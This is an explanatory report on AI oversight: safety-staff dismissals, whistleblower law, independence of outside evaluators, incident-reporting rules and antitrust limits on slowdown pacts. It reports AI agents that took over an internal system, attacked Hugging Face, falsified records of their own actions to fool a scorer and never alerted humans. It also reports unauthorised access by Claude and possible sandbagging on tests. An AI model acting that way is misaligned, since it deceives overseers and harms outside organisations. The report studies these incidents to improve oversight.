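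Robinson argued mainly against iterative deployment. He wrote that this trial-and-error method "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the models become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quoted further passages, in which he said he wanted AI companies to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow planning, so that one human error couldn't cause a disaster. He also wrote that he had never met an OpenAI colleague with experience in aircraft or reactor safety, and that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time even to consider large changes. He concluded that stronger incentives had to come from outside.

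OpenAI replied that it was improving security, monitoring and its work with outside evaluators. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down".

Both statements can be true, since the August and September pauses followed failures, which fits Robinson's account of trial and error, whereas OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra before customers could use it. His essay is strong evidence of how a senior insider experienced the pace of work, but weaker evidence about any particular release. Boeing's history also casts doubt on his remedy, because the company had many people with aviation experience and still gave in to commercial pressure.

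### The dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang at about the same time. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine its models' behaviour. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

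OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. On 8 October they published a four-page letter denying it. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, set out what each says happened:

- **Korbak** says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR was my job".
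- **Wang** says OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff hadn't acted on her request to remove it.
- **Balesni** believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety above its short-term interests.

They also denied telling the news site The Information about concerns that Astra was hard to monitor. The letter said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct and several clear violations. It did not link the dismissals to METR or publish the details.

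The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company with valuable secrets needs rules about sharing them, and safety staff can break those rules like anyone else. A company can also enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people it finds inconvenient. Joshua Achiam, who had left his post as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, didn't think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret, but argued it was crucial to know what kind of information was involved.

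An investigator could compare these cases with how OpenAI treated other employees who shared similar material with a customer or supplier. Dismissals would support OpenAI's account, while warnings alone would support the researchers'. The investigator could also check whether the written rules covered Korbak's conversations with METR, and whether anyone had complained about him before METR published its findings in late August.

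In a similar earlier dispute, OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He said the company had objected to a document he shared with outside researchers and had earlier reprimanded him for sending the board a memo about poor security. OpenAI denied that raising concerns had led to his dismissal.

The dismissals could discourage dissent even if they were justified. Remaining staff know that three colleagues who dealt with safety lost their jobs, but they don't know which action to avoid. A cautious employee would tell outsiders, and perhaps committees, less. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that the three addressed their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and its Safety Advisory Group, among others. Of those two, only the Safety and Security Committee, which is a board committee, is independent enough of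 management to review the case credibly.

### What whistleblower law protects

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report a breach of the law. California's labour code, for example, protects any employee who tells a government agency or a superior about conduct they reasonably believe to be illegal. That leaves a gap in AI, where a dangerous decision may be legal.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, also known as SB 53, partly fills it. Since January 2026, a frontier developer may not punish certain employees for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. It also protects reports that a developer has violated the act itself. Four conditions limit this protection:

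- The person must be an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Contractors and most product engineers don't qualify.
- They must have reasonable cause to believe what they report.
- The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident.
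- They must report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague in a similar role with the power to investigate or correct the problem.

An employee who sues must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons. This helps employees because the company usually holds the records. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, with monthly updates to the person who used it and quarterly updates to the company's directors.

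Many of the concerns in the 2023–2026 incidents would fall outside the act. A tester who thought the flattering GPT-4o update felt wrong couldn't have pointed to a specific catastrophe, although the lawsuits allege that the model later contributed to several deaths. Robinson's complaint about culture was probably too general, and he took it to the public. An employee who warned the attorney general in early July that OpenAI's agents had taken over an internal system would have had a better claim, but would still have needed to connect the takeover to a catastrophic danger.

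Other laws fill some of the remaining gaps. A 2016 federal law protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of the law. Since Anthropic listed its shares, its staff also have the protection that public company employees get for reporting securities fraud, which could include misleading investors about safety. In the European Union, whistleblowing rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. They can protect even a worker who goes public, for instance if the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

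California's act doesn't protect employees who talk to journalists, and it doesn't list independent evaluators among the people to whom employees may safely report. The act therefore doesn't protect a researcher who tells METR more than the company has authorised, however serious the danger.

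## Outside evaluators, investigators and auditors

A developer can't fire outside evaluators or cut their salaries, but it usually decides whether they get access to a model. It also sets the scope of their work, may remove passages from what they publish, and can decline to invite them again. Outside evaluators can therefore have almost as much reason to please the company as its employees do.

Because companies grant access voluntarily, the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios in July 2026, "you have to stay on their good side".

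That is one person's account, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) described similar conditions across the industry at the end of 2025. Most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user. The few with greater access usually worked under confidential contracts, and developers could strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of their work. Some developers' reports didn't name the evaluators.

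Evaluators' dependence on developers can distort results even if no evaluator lowers its standards. Suppose a developer starts with equal numbers of strict and lenient evaluators. After each release it invites back 90 per cent of the lenient ones but only 60 per cent of the strict ones, perhaps because strict evaluators ask for more data and cause more arguments. After four releases, the lenient outnumber the strict by about five to one.

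Nobody outside the companies can tell whether developers invite evaluators back less often after unfavourable reports, because the contracts are confidential. A researcher with a full list of invitations could check. Evaluators sometimes criticise developers in public, as Apollo Research did when it said OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. Brundage and colleagues cite British and American government testers who found problems that developers fixed before release.

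### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence that the terms of hiring matter comes from a two-year study of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had been required to submit a yearly report by an outside auditor, whom the plant chose and paid. An auditing firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for false reports.

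These safeguards didn't work. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000. With fees that low, some auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator on 473 plants. They chose about half at random for a new system, which made four changes:

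- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks.

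Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for airborne particles, with most of those readings just below it, but back-checks found 59 per cent of plants above it. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied. The new system cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. Some auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from hiring more honest firms.

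The plants' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). The dirtiest plants accounted for the reduction, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit. The pollution estimate is less certain than the one for false reports because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group affect it heavily. When the researchers capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

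Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they couldn't measure each one's effect. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but they had not randomized it separately. They also thought some of the changes would do little alone. For example, a plant that could still choose its auditor could look for a lenient one even if a central pool paid the fee.

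Some of these features would transfer to AI more easily than others.

| Feature | In Gujarat | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 18 auditing firms took part in the first year | Possible, but few organisations have the skills |
| Central payment | A fixed fee from a pool | Possible, for example through a charge on all developers |
| Back-checks | A second reading of the same pollutant at the same place | Possible for repeatable tests on a saved copy of a model, but harder for expert judgements |
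| Pay for accuracy | Based on the gap between two readings | Hard, because nobody can measure the true risk of a catastrophe |
| Access | Plants had to submit an audit | Developers usually decide whom to admit |
| Penalties | The regulator could close a plant | Depends on the law |

Changing who pays would not be enough to make AI evaluators independent. METR is not paid by OpenAI for its assessments, but OpenAI can still end METR's access to its models. The closest equivalent to the Gujarat reform would be for someone other than the developer to choose the evaluator and guarantee it access to the model and enough computing power.

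### Rating agencies that depend on their clients

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Many earn their fees from the companies that issue the debt, so a company that expects a poor rating from one agency can hire a different one.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of the effect. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams at one credit rating agency that judged the same kind of complex debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the business, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business to lose. Neither study assigned clients at random, so their evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat,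 but it supports the same conclusion.

Duflo and colleagues accept that concern for reputation helps keep a few well-known rating agencies honest, but think American experience shows that it isn't enough without oversight. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement under which agencies would be paid upfront. That makes it harder for an issuer to pay only for a rating it likes, but the issuer can still choose the agency.

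AI auditors could depend on each client even more than Gujarat's auditors did, because there are so few frontier developers. In Gujarat, a team could audit up to 15 plants a year, so a fully booked team that lost one client lost a fifteenth of its work, whereas an AI auditor with five equal clients would lose a fifth. Brundage and colleagues warn of this danger, citing the Enron and Wirecard accounting scandals as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

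### METR and Redwood's six days at OpenAI

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion shows how much the terms of access can affect a report. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

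OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked them to add. OpenAI limited the period under review to 26 June–13 July. The researchers could not assess earlier misbehaviour in training, later attacks on OpenAI's own systems, or the company's response and planned repairs.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except the general scope and terms of the work. In return, the researchers could publish a statement about the removals at the top of the report. The statement said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. If OpenAI had insisted on removing an important finding, the researchers could have told readers that something was missing without revealing what it was.

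The researchers were also free to disclose gaps in their data. In their second draft, they estimated that the roughly 285 agent records they had received covered a minority of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI checked and put the share at about 30 per cent. It then invited the researchers back and supplied almost 1,200 records, including some they already had. The final set covered just over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board.

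The extra records changed the findings. The researchers didn't learn until their third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of the records of their own actions. At least 96 records, about 7 per cent, contained clear signs of this. An agent could appear to run one command while running another. The agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer that they expected to read the records, although OpenAI hadn't set one up. The falsifications found were small tests, but the researchers warned that they could have missed subtler ones.

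Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents were mainly trying to trick the scorer. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but very few considered alerting a human, and none did. The introduction to OpenAI's own report instead called the agents' actions "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations", though the report discusses cheating later. The two reports aren't fully independent, because the outside investigation informed OpenAI's analysis.

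The researchers couldn't check everything within the agreed scope. They couldn't question the model that had led the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They had to ask OpenAI for data instead of searching its systems themselves. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although that model had taken part in the attack. One of Sol's summaries didn't make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The researchers saw no sign that Sol had lied to them, but couldn't rule it out.

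Wijk and colleagues were unusually frank about their dependence on OpenAI. They wrote that METR relies on good relationships with companies, and that a critical report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These concerns affected some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. Moore and colleagues' experiments suggest that people who admit a bias may still underestimate it, so a second team with no stake in future access would be a useful check.

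The researchers couldn't examine how OpenAI handled the warnings. OpenAI reviewed that separately with outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, under the oversight of its board's Safety and Security Committee.

### Auditing the company as well as the model

Brundage and colleagues want to replace arrangements like this with regular audits. In a frontier AI audit, as they define it, a third party with secure access to private information rigorously checks whether a developer's safety and security claims are true and whether its practices meet relevant standards.

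An auditor would examine the whole company, including how it protects its models from theft, how its staff use unreleased models and who makes safety decisions. Such an auditor could have investigated why OpenAI's tests resumed on 7 July. The audit's findings would expire when the facts behind them changed, for example after a major update to a model.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves:

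- **Level 1** matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mostly judges a particular system. They recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI and count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples.
- **Level 2** requires more private information, less trust in the company's statements and a broader look at the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
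- **Levels 3 and 4** require auditors to check still more for themselves. At level 4, they could rule out serious deception by the company. Neither level is yet feasible.

To protect independence, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait a set period before moving between auditing and the industry. Standard contracts would make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor. A separate body, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies, would set standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

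The proposal draws on failures in other industries, but nobody has tested it as a whole. Some of its many co-authors work for organisations that already evaluate AI or could supply audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they may benefit if it succeeds. The argument may still be right, but this potential conflict of interest is a reason to try different arrangements and measure the results, as Duflo and colleagues did.

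### A review of Google DeepMind's safety case

When a developer publishes its safety argument, outsiders can review it without the developer's permission. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, April 2026) examined Google DeepMind's published argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. Google DeepMind reasoned that a model would need both to understand its own situation and to evade oversight as effectively as the most skilled humans, and it used tests to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

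Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the work for three months. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified its main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft. They found several gaps:

- Google DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm".
- It was unclear whether "internal deployment" meant use by one research group or by Google's roughly 185,000 employees.
- It was also unclear whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research.
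- The company hadn't proved that Gemini wasn't deliberately doing badly on the tests.

The reviewers also doubted that causing severe harm requires exceptional stealth. Software failures have caused large losses without a skilled saboteur. In 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million in 45 minutes.

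CrowdStrike's failure is a good counterexample because it shows that one change can do enormous damage if ordinary checks miss it. Knight Capital's is weaker because its loss was less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both were accidents, so they don't show how easily a model could get a deliberately harmful change past a reviewer. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacked these abilities on the tasks Google DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in real use.

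The reviewers judged the safety case by the standard for a deployment decision, which may be unfair if the safety case was only research. They praised its clarity and said its gaps reflected the state of the field. Even so, the review shows that outsiders can find important weaknesses without the developer's help. Unlike the team at OpenAI, the reviewers could choose their own questions, but they couldn't see private evidence that might have answered some of them.

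Barrett and colleagues weren't completely free of the developer's influence either. They worried that criticism might discourage companies from publishing safety cases, and took care to be constructive. Requiring companies to publish would reduce that worry, because a company couldn't respond to criticism by keeping its next safety case secret.

### Secrecy, security, scarce experts and false reassurance

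Developers have good reasons to keep some information private, since training details can help a rival and details of an attack can help a criminal. But outsiders can still examine private information, as financial auditors routinely do with confidential records. OpenAI let the METR and Redwood team study unredacted agent records on its premises, then limited the report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Barrett and colleagues suggest that when a developer withholds evidence from a safety case, it should say that the evidence exists, explain how the argument depends on it and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers. The dispute over OpenAI's contacts with METR showed that an agreement should also specify what employees may tell an evaluator, so that they don't have to guess.

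Security is a harder problem, because every outsider with access to a model is another person a thief could target. Working on the developer's premises reduces that risk but makes evaluators more dependent on the company for equipment and data. OpenAI initially let the team process 40 million tokens (small pieces of text) a minute and raised the limit to 400 million by the third visit. Without that increase, the team would have analysed much less in the same time. A contract could guarantee enough computing power in advance, so that evaluators wouldn't have to ask for it while investigating the company.

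Expertise is scarce too. The people who best understand frontier models often work for the companies that build them, and making them wait a long time before becoming auditors would shrink the supply further. Brundage and colleagues suggest that several organisations could combine their skills for one audit. Time is also short. The six people who reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case would have needed roughly two and a half weeks working full-time, longer than many of the testing periods before recent releases. Starting the review during development would give reviewers more time.

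An audit can also make people more confident than they should be. Regulators in Gujarat at least knew that the audits were unreliable and largely ignored them, but a customer choosing an AI model may not know what an evaluator was allowed to see. Assurance levels would help only if customers understood them and developers couldn't advertise an audit without stating its level. Someone who heard only that METR had investigated OpenAI might reasonably assume that METR had approved OpenAI's repairs, which it never examined. An audit summary should therefore present the auditors' conclusions alongside a list of what they didn't check.

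## Laws and agreements that reduce the pressure

Outside evaluators need a developer's permission to examine a model unless a law gives them access. Laws can also reduce the pressure on developers by requiring every company to run the same tests, so that none falls behind its competitors by running them. Requiring companies to report serious faults makes hiding one riskier.

Anthropic supported California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) in 2025. It wrote in a letter that without the act, developers could face "growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". The letter appears in the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for lawmakers.

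### How large a penalty has to be

In the earlier game between two firms, brief testing was the better strategy when it had a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Suppose a regulator now detects and fines every firm that tests briefly. The table shows the payoffs on the same scale, where winning safely is worth 1.

| Tests by firm A and firm B | No fine | Fine of 0.15 | Fine of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
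| Full, full | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80, 0.80 |
| Brief, full | 0.90, 0.54 | 0.75, 0.54 | 0.70, 0.54 |
| Brief, brief | 0.72, 0.72 | 0.57, 0.57 | 0.52, 0.52 |

A fine above 0.10 removes the gain from cutting tests while a rival tests fully. But if both firms already test briefly, a fine of 0.15 won't make either switch to full testing alone, because its payoff would fall from 0.57 to 0.54. With a fine above 0.18, full testing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Both firms then get 0.80 and pay no fines, compared with 0.72 each without the rule. A company can therefore sincerely want a law that restricts it, as long as the law also restricts its rivals.

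If winning is worth $10 billion, the fine has to exceed $1.8 billion to deter a violation, or $7.2 billion if the regulator catches only one offender in four. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The European Union can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual sales, or $1.5 billion for a company that sells $50 billion a year. The comparison is rough, because a company found to have broken the law may also lose customers, and the EU can restrict a model's sale.

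A duty to report works in a similar way. Suppose reporting a fault would cost a company $20 million in lost sales, and the fault has a one in five chance of becoming public anyway. Staying silent then costs $4 million on average, so the penalty for hiding the fault would have to exceed $80 million to make reporting cheaper. If protected whistleblowers raised the chance of discovery to one in two, a penalty above $20 million would be enough.

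### Incident reporting in California, New York and the EU

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act in March, and it takes effect in January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The EU's AI Act sets a general duty to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice for developers sets the deadlines.

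| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm from a catastrophic risk, or some cases of a model deceiving its developer | The same | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights; the code also lists serious security breaches |
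| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |
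| Incidents in internal testing | Only if they fit the narrow definition | The same | Disputed |

Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They require smaller frontier developers to report too, but set fines only for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Large developers must also send the state regular confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

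The company is the first to decide whether an incident is reportable. OpenAI, for example, investigates an incident and then assesses whether it meets the legal criteria. The law therefore relies on the judgement of people who may prefer not to report.

### Why California didn't require a report of the Hugging Face intrusion

The Hugging Face intrusion was the first big test of California's law, and OpenAI apparently had no duty to report it. Jonathan Snow, a state emergency official, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

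*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why a developer may not have to report an incident. Three of the law's four categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and only if the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought the last condition was the hardest to meet, because the incident hurt nobody and did limited financial damage.

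Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, before METR and Redwood found that agents had falsified some of their own records. That finding strengthens the case that the agents were deceptive, but not the case that they made a catastrophe materially more likely. It also illustrates a circular problem that Arnold and Llerena identified. A state may need a detailed investigation to know whether an incident is reportable, but the report is supposed to give the state that information.

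A broader law might have led OpenAI to file a report before the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. On 5 July OpenAI's staff had evidence that agents had taken over an internal system. If that had been reportable, the deadline would have been 8 July under New York's 72-hour rule and 10 July under the EU code's five-day limit for serious security breaches. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. An early report might not have prevented the attack, since neither state's law gives the office that receives reports the power to stop a test, but somebody outside OpenAI could have asked why the tests were resuming.

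The report might also have contained very little. California's form has fields for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use, but no field for whether staff had seen earlier warnings. Arnold and Llerena want states to cover loss of control and model theft even if nobody is harmed, and to be able to demand more information.

Commercial pressure can affect the laws meant to limit it. SB 53's scope is narrow partly because of late changes. According to the legislative analysis, amendments limited some categories of incident to those that cause harm, dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that lawmakers weakened the act after lobbying by the technology industry.

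OpenAI had lobbied against the act, but after the intrusion it asked California to strengthen it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that the company wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The proposal would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but not necessarily the earlier takeover of OpenAI's own software store. OpenAI made the request in the last days of the legislative session, which left little time to act on it.

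### The European Commission's inquiries

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. It soon used this power to question OpenAI about the Hugging Face intrusion and Anthropic about Claude's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Its AI Office sent both companies formal requests for information after judging that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

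By early December the European Commission was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal investigations could open that month.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the act covers these incidents. The act excludes research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. OpenAI never planned to release the model that led the intrusion, so a lawyer could argue that everything the model did was research. That defence is weaker for any model involved that was already on sale in Europe.

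The exclusion also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test stops being laboratory research once its agents are running commands on another company's servers. The companies could answer that they never meant to test anything in the real world and had told the models that the environment was closed.

The outcome matters beyond these two cases because the most dangerous version of a model may exist only during research. If the exclusion covers that whole period, Europe's large fines will apply mostly to the safer versions that customers use.

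### Investigating accidents without assigning blame

A regulator looks for a breach of the rules, which gives people under investigation a reason to say as little as possible. Aviation separates enforcement from the search for causes. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration writes and enforces the rules, while the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes, determines their probable cause and recommends changes. The NTSB can't fine anyone or change a rule, and American law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

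The US National Transportation Safety Board began in 1967 with administrative ties to the Department of Transportation, which includes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Congress made the board fully independent from 1975, because an investigator may have to conclude that the regulator contributed to a crash. In September 2019, for example, the board criticised the assumptions about pilots' reactions that Boeing had used when the FAA certified the 737 MAX.

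Manufacturers and airlines help the NTSB gather facts because they know the equipment best, but they don't take part in its analysis. The board's separation from politics is less secure. President Trump dismissed one of its members, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

Aviation also collects reports of near misses. Since 1976, pilots and others have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish the people who send them. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the FAA. At OpenAI, the message board in May and the network scan in June were near misses of this kind.

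The United States has tried a similar body for computer security. The Cyber Safety Review Board, created in 2022, reported in 2024 that avoidable errors at Microsoft had allowed Chinese hackers to read American officials' email. But the board had no power to compel evidence, and some of its members worked for technology companies. The Department of Homeland Security, which ran the board, dismissed all the board's members in January 2025 while they were investigating another Chinese hacking campaign.

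An AI version would need at least the following:

- **Early notice.** Developers would have to report near misses as well as harm, because an AI incident can stay hidden inside a company in a way that a plane crash can't.
- **Preserved evidence.** Developers would have to keep records and a copy of every model involved. METR and Redwood couldn't question the model that led the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had deactivated it.
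- **Power to compel.** Investigators would need to choose their own questions, search the company's systems and interview staff. They could then examine decisions such as the restart of 7 July, which METR and Redwood had agreed to leave out.
- **Protected testimony.** Employers couldn't punish staff for what they told investigators.
- **Secure funding and computing.** The body would need enough of both to analyse millions of actions without asking the company for help.
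- **Public answers.** Developers and regulators would have to say whether they accepted each recommendation, and why.

An AI investigator would have one advantage over the NTSB because a saved model, unlike a crashed aircraft, can be restarted from the same point hundreds of times. Anthropic used this method to study its own incidents.

### What competitors may agree to

Companies could also agree among themselves to slow down or test for longer. In July 2026 employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter arguing that no company could slow down alone. The signatories wanted the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that would allow developers to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026).

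The letter asked for the means to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown. These would presumably include ways to check whether a rival is secretly training a larger model. Reliable checks could make a firm confident enough in its rival to test fully. In the two-firm game with a 30 per cent chance of disaster, full testing was the better choice only for a firm at least 58 per cent confident that its rival would do the same.

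A copy of the list from 28 July had 1,134 signatories, about a quarter of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191, Meta 62, and all other companies only 18. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The letter therefore had senior supporters at several leading companies, but it didn't show that everyone whose participation would matter was willing to slow down.

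Competitors may lawfully petition the government together, but agreeing to delay their products is much riskier because American antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Customers who win a case can collect three times their losses. Good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that it would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that an industry can't justify restricting competition on the grounds that competition is harmful.

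On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. They argued that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The subscribers would have to show more than similar opinions, since each company may decide by itself to slow down. But a public offer to wait if rivals also wait could look like an invitation to collude, even though careful firms in the game would use such offers to build trust.

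Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one. Each position makes sense for a different kind of cooperation. Companies can probably share test methods and warnings about attacks under existing law, especially if they don't discuss prices or launch dates. Joint promises to delay training are the agreements most likely to need a waiver.

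The case against a waiver is that companies might use safety talks to raise prices or exclude rivals. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reported that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. With guidance, companies would know what the government considers legal, but private customers could still sue.

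A law requiring every developer to test or wait would avoid much of this problem, because the companies would be obeying the law rather than an agreement with one another. In July, Amodei called for mandatory testing, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would test models before release, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). The September pledge at the White House did not go that far.

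### Who might benefit from the rules, and who might escape them

Rules can protect large companies from new rivals. A monitoring system that costs $50 million a year would take 0.1 per cent of sales at a company that sells $50 billion, but 10 per cent at one that sells $500 million. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quoted Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, as saying that OpenAI's proposals could create a "moat" around established developers, though he accepted that the protections might be necessary. OpenAI had warned in 2025 that young companies often couldn't absorb such costs.

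California reduces the burden on small developers by exempting those with less than $500 million in revenue from most of its law's duties. Industry groups objected that a small company can also build a dangerous model, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. A lawmaker can't fully address both the burden on small developers and the danger from their models, but could base the strictest duties on a model's tested abilities and help small developers pay for the tests.

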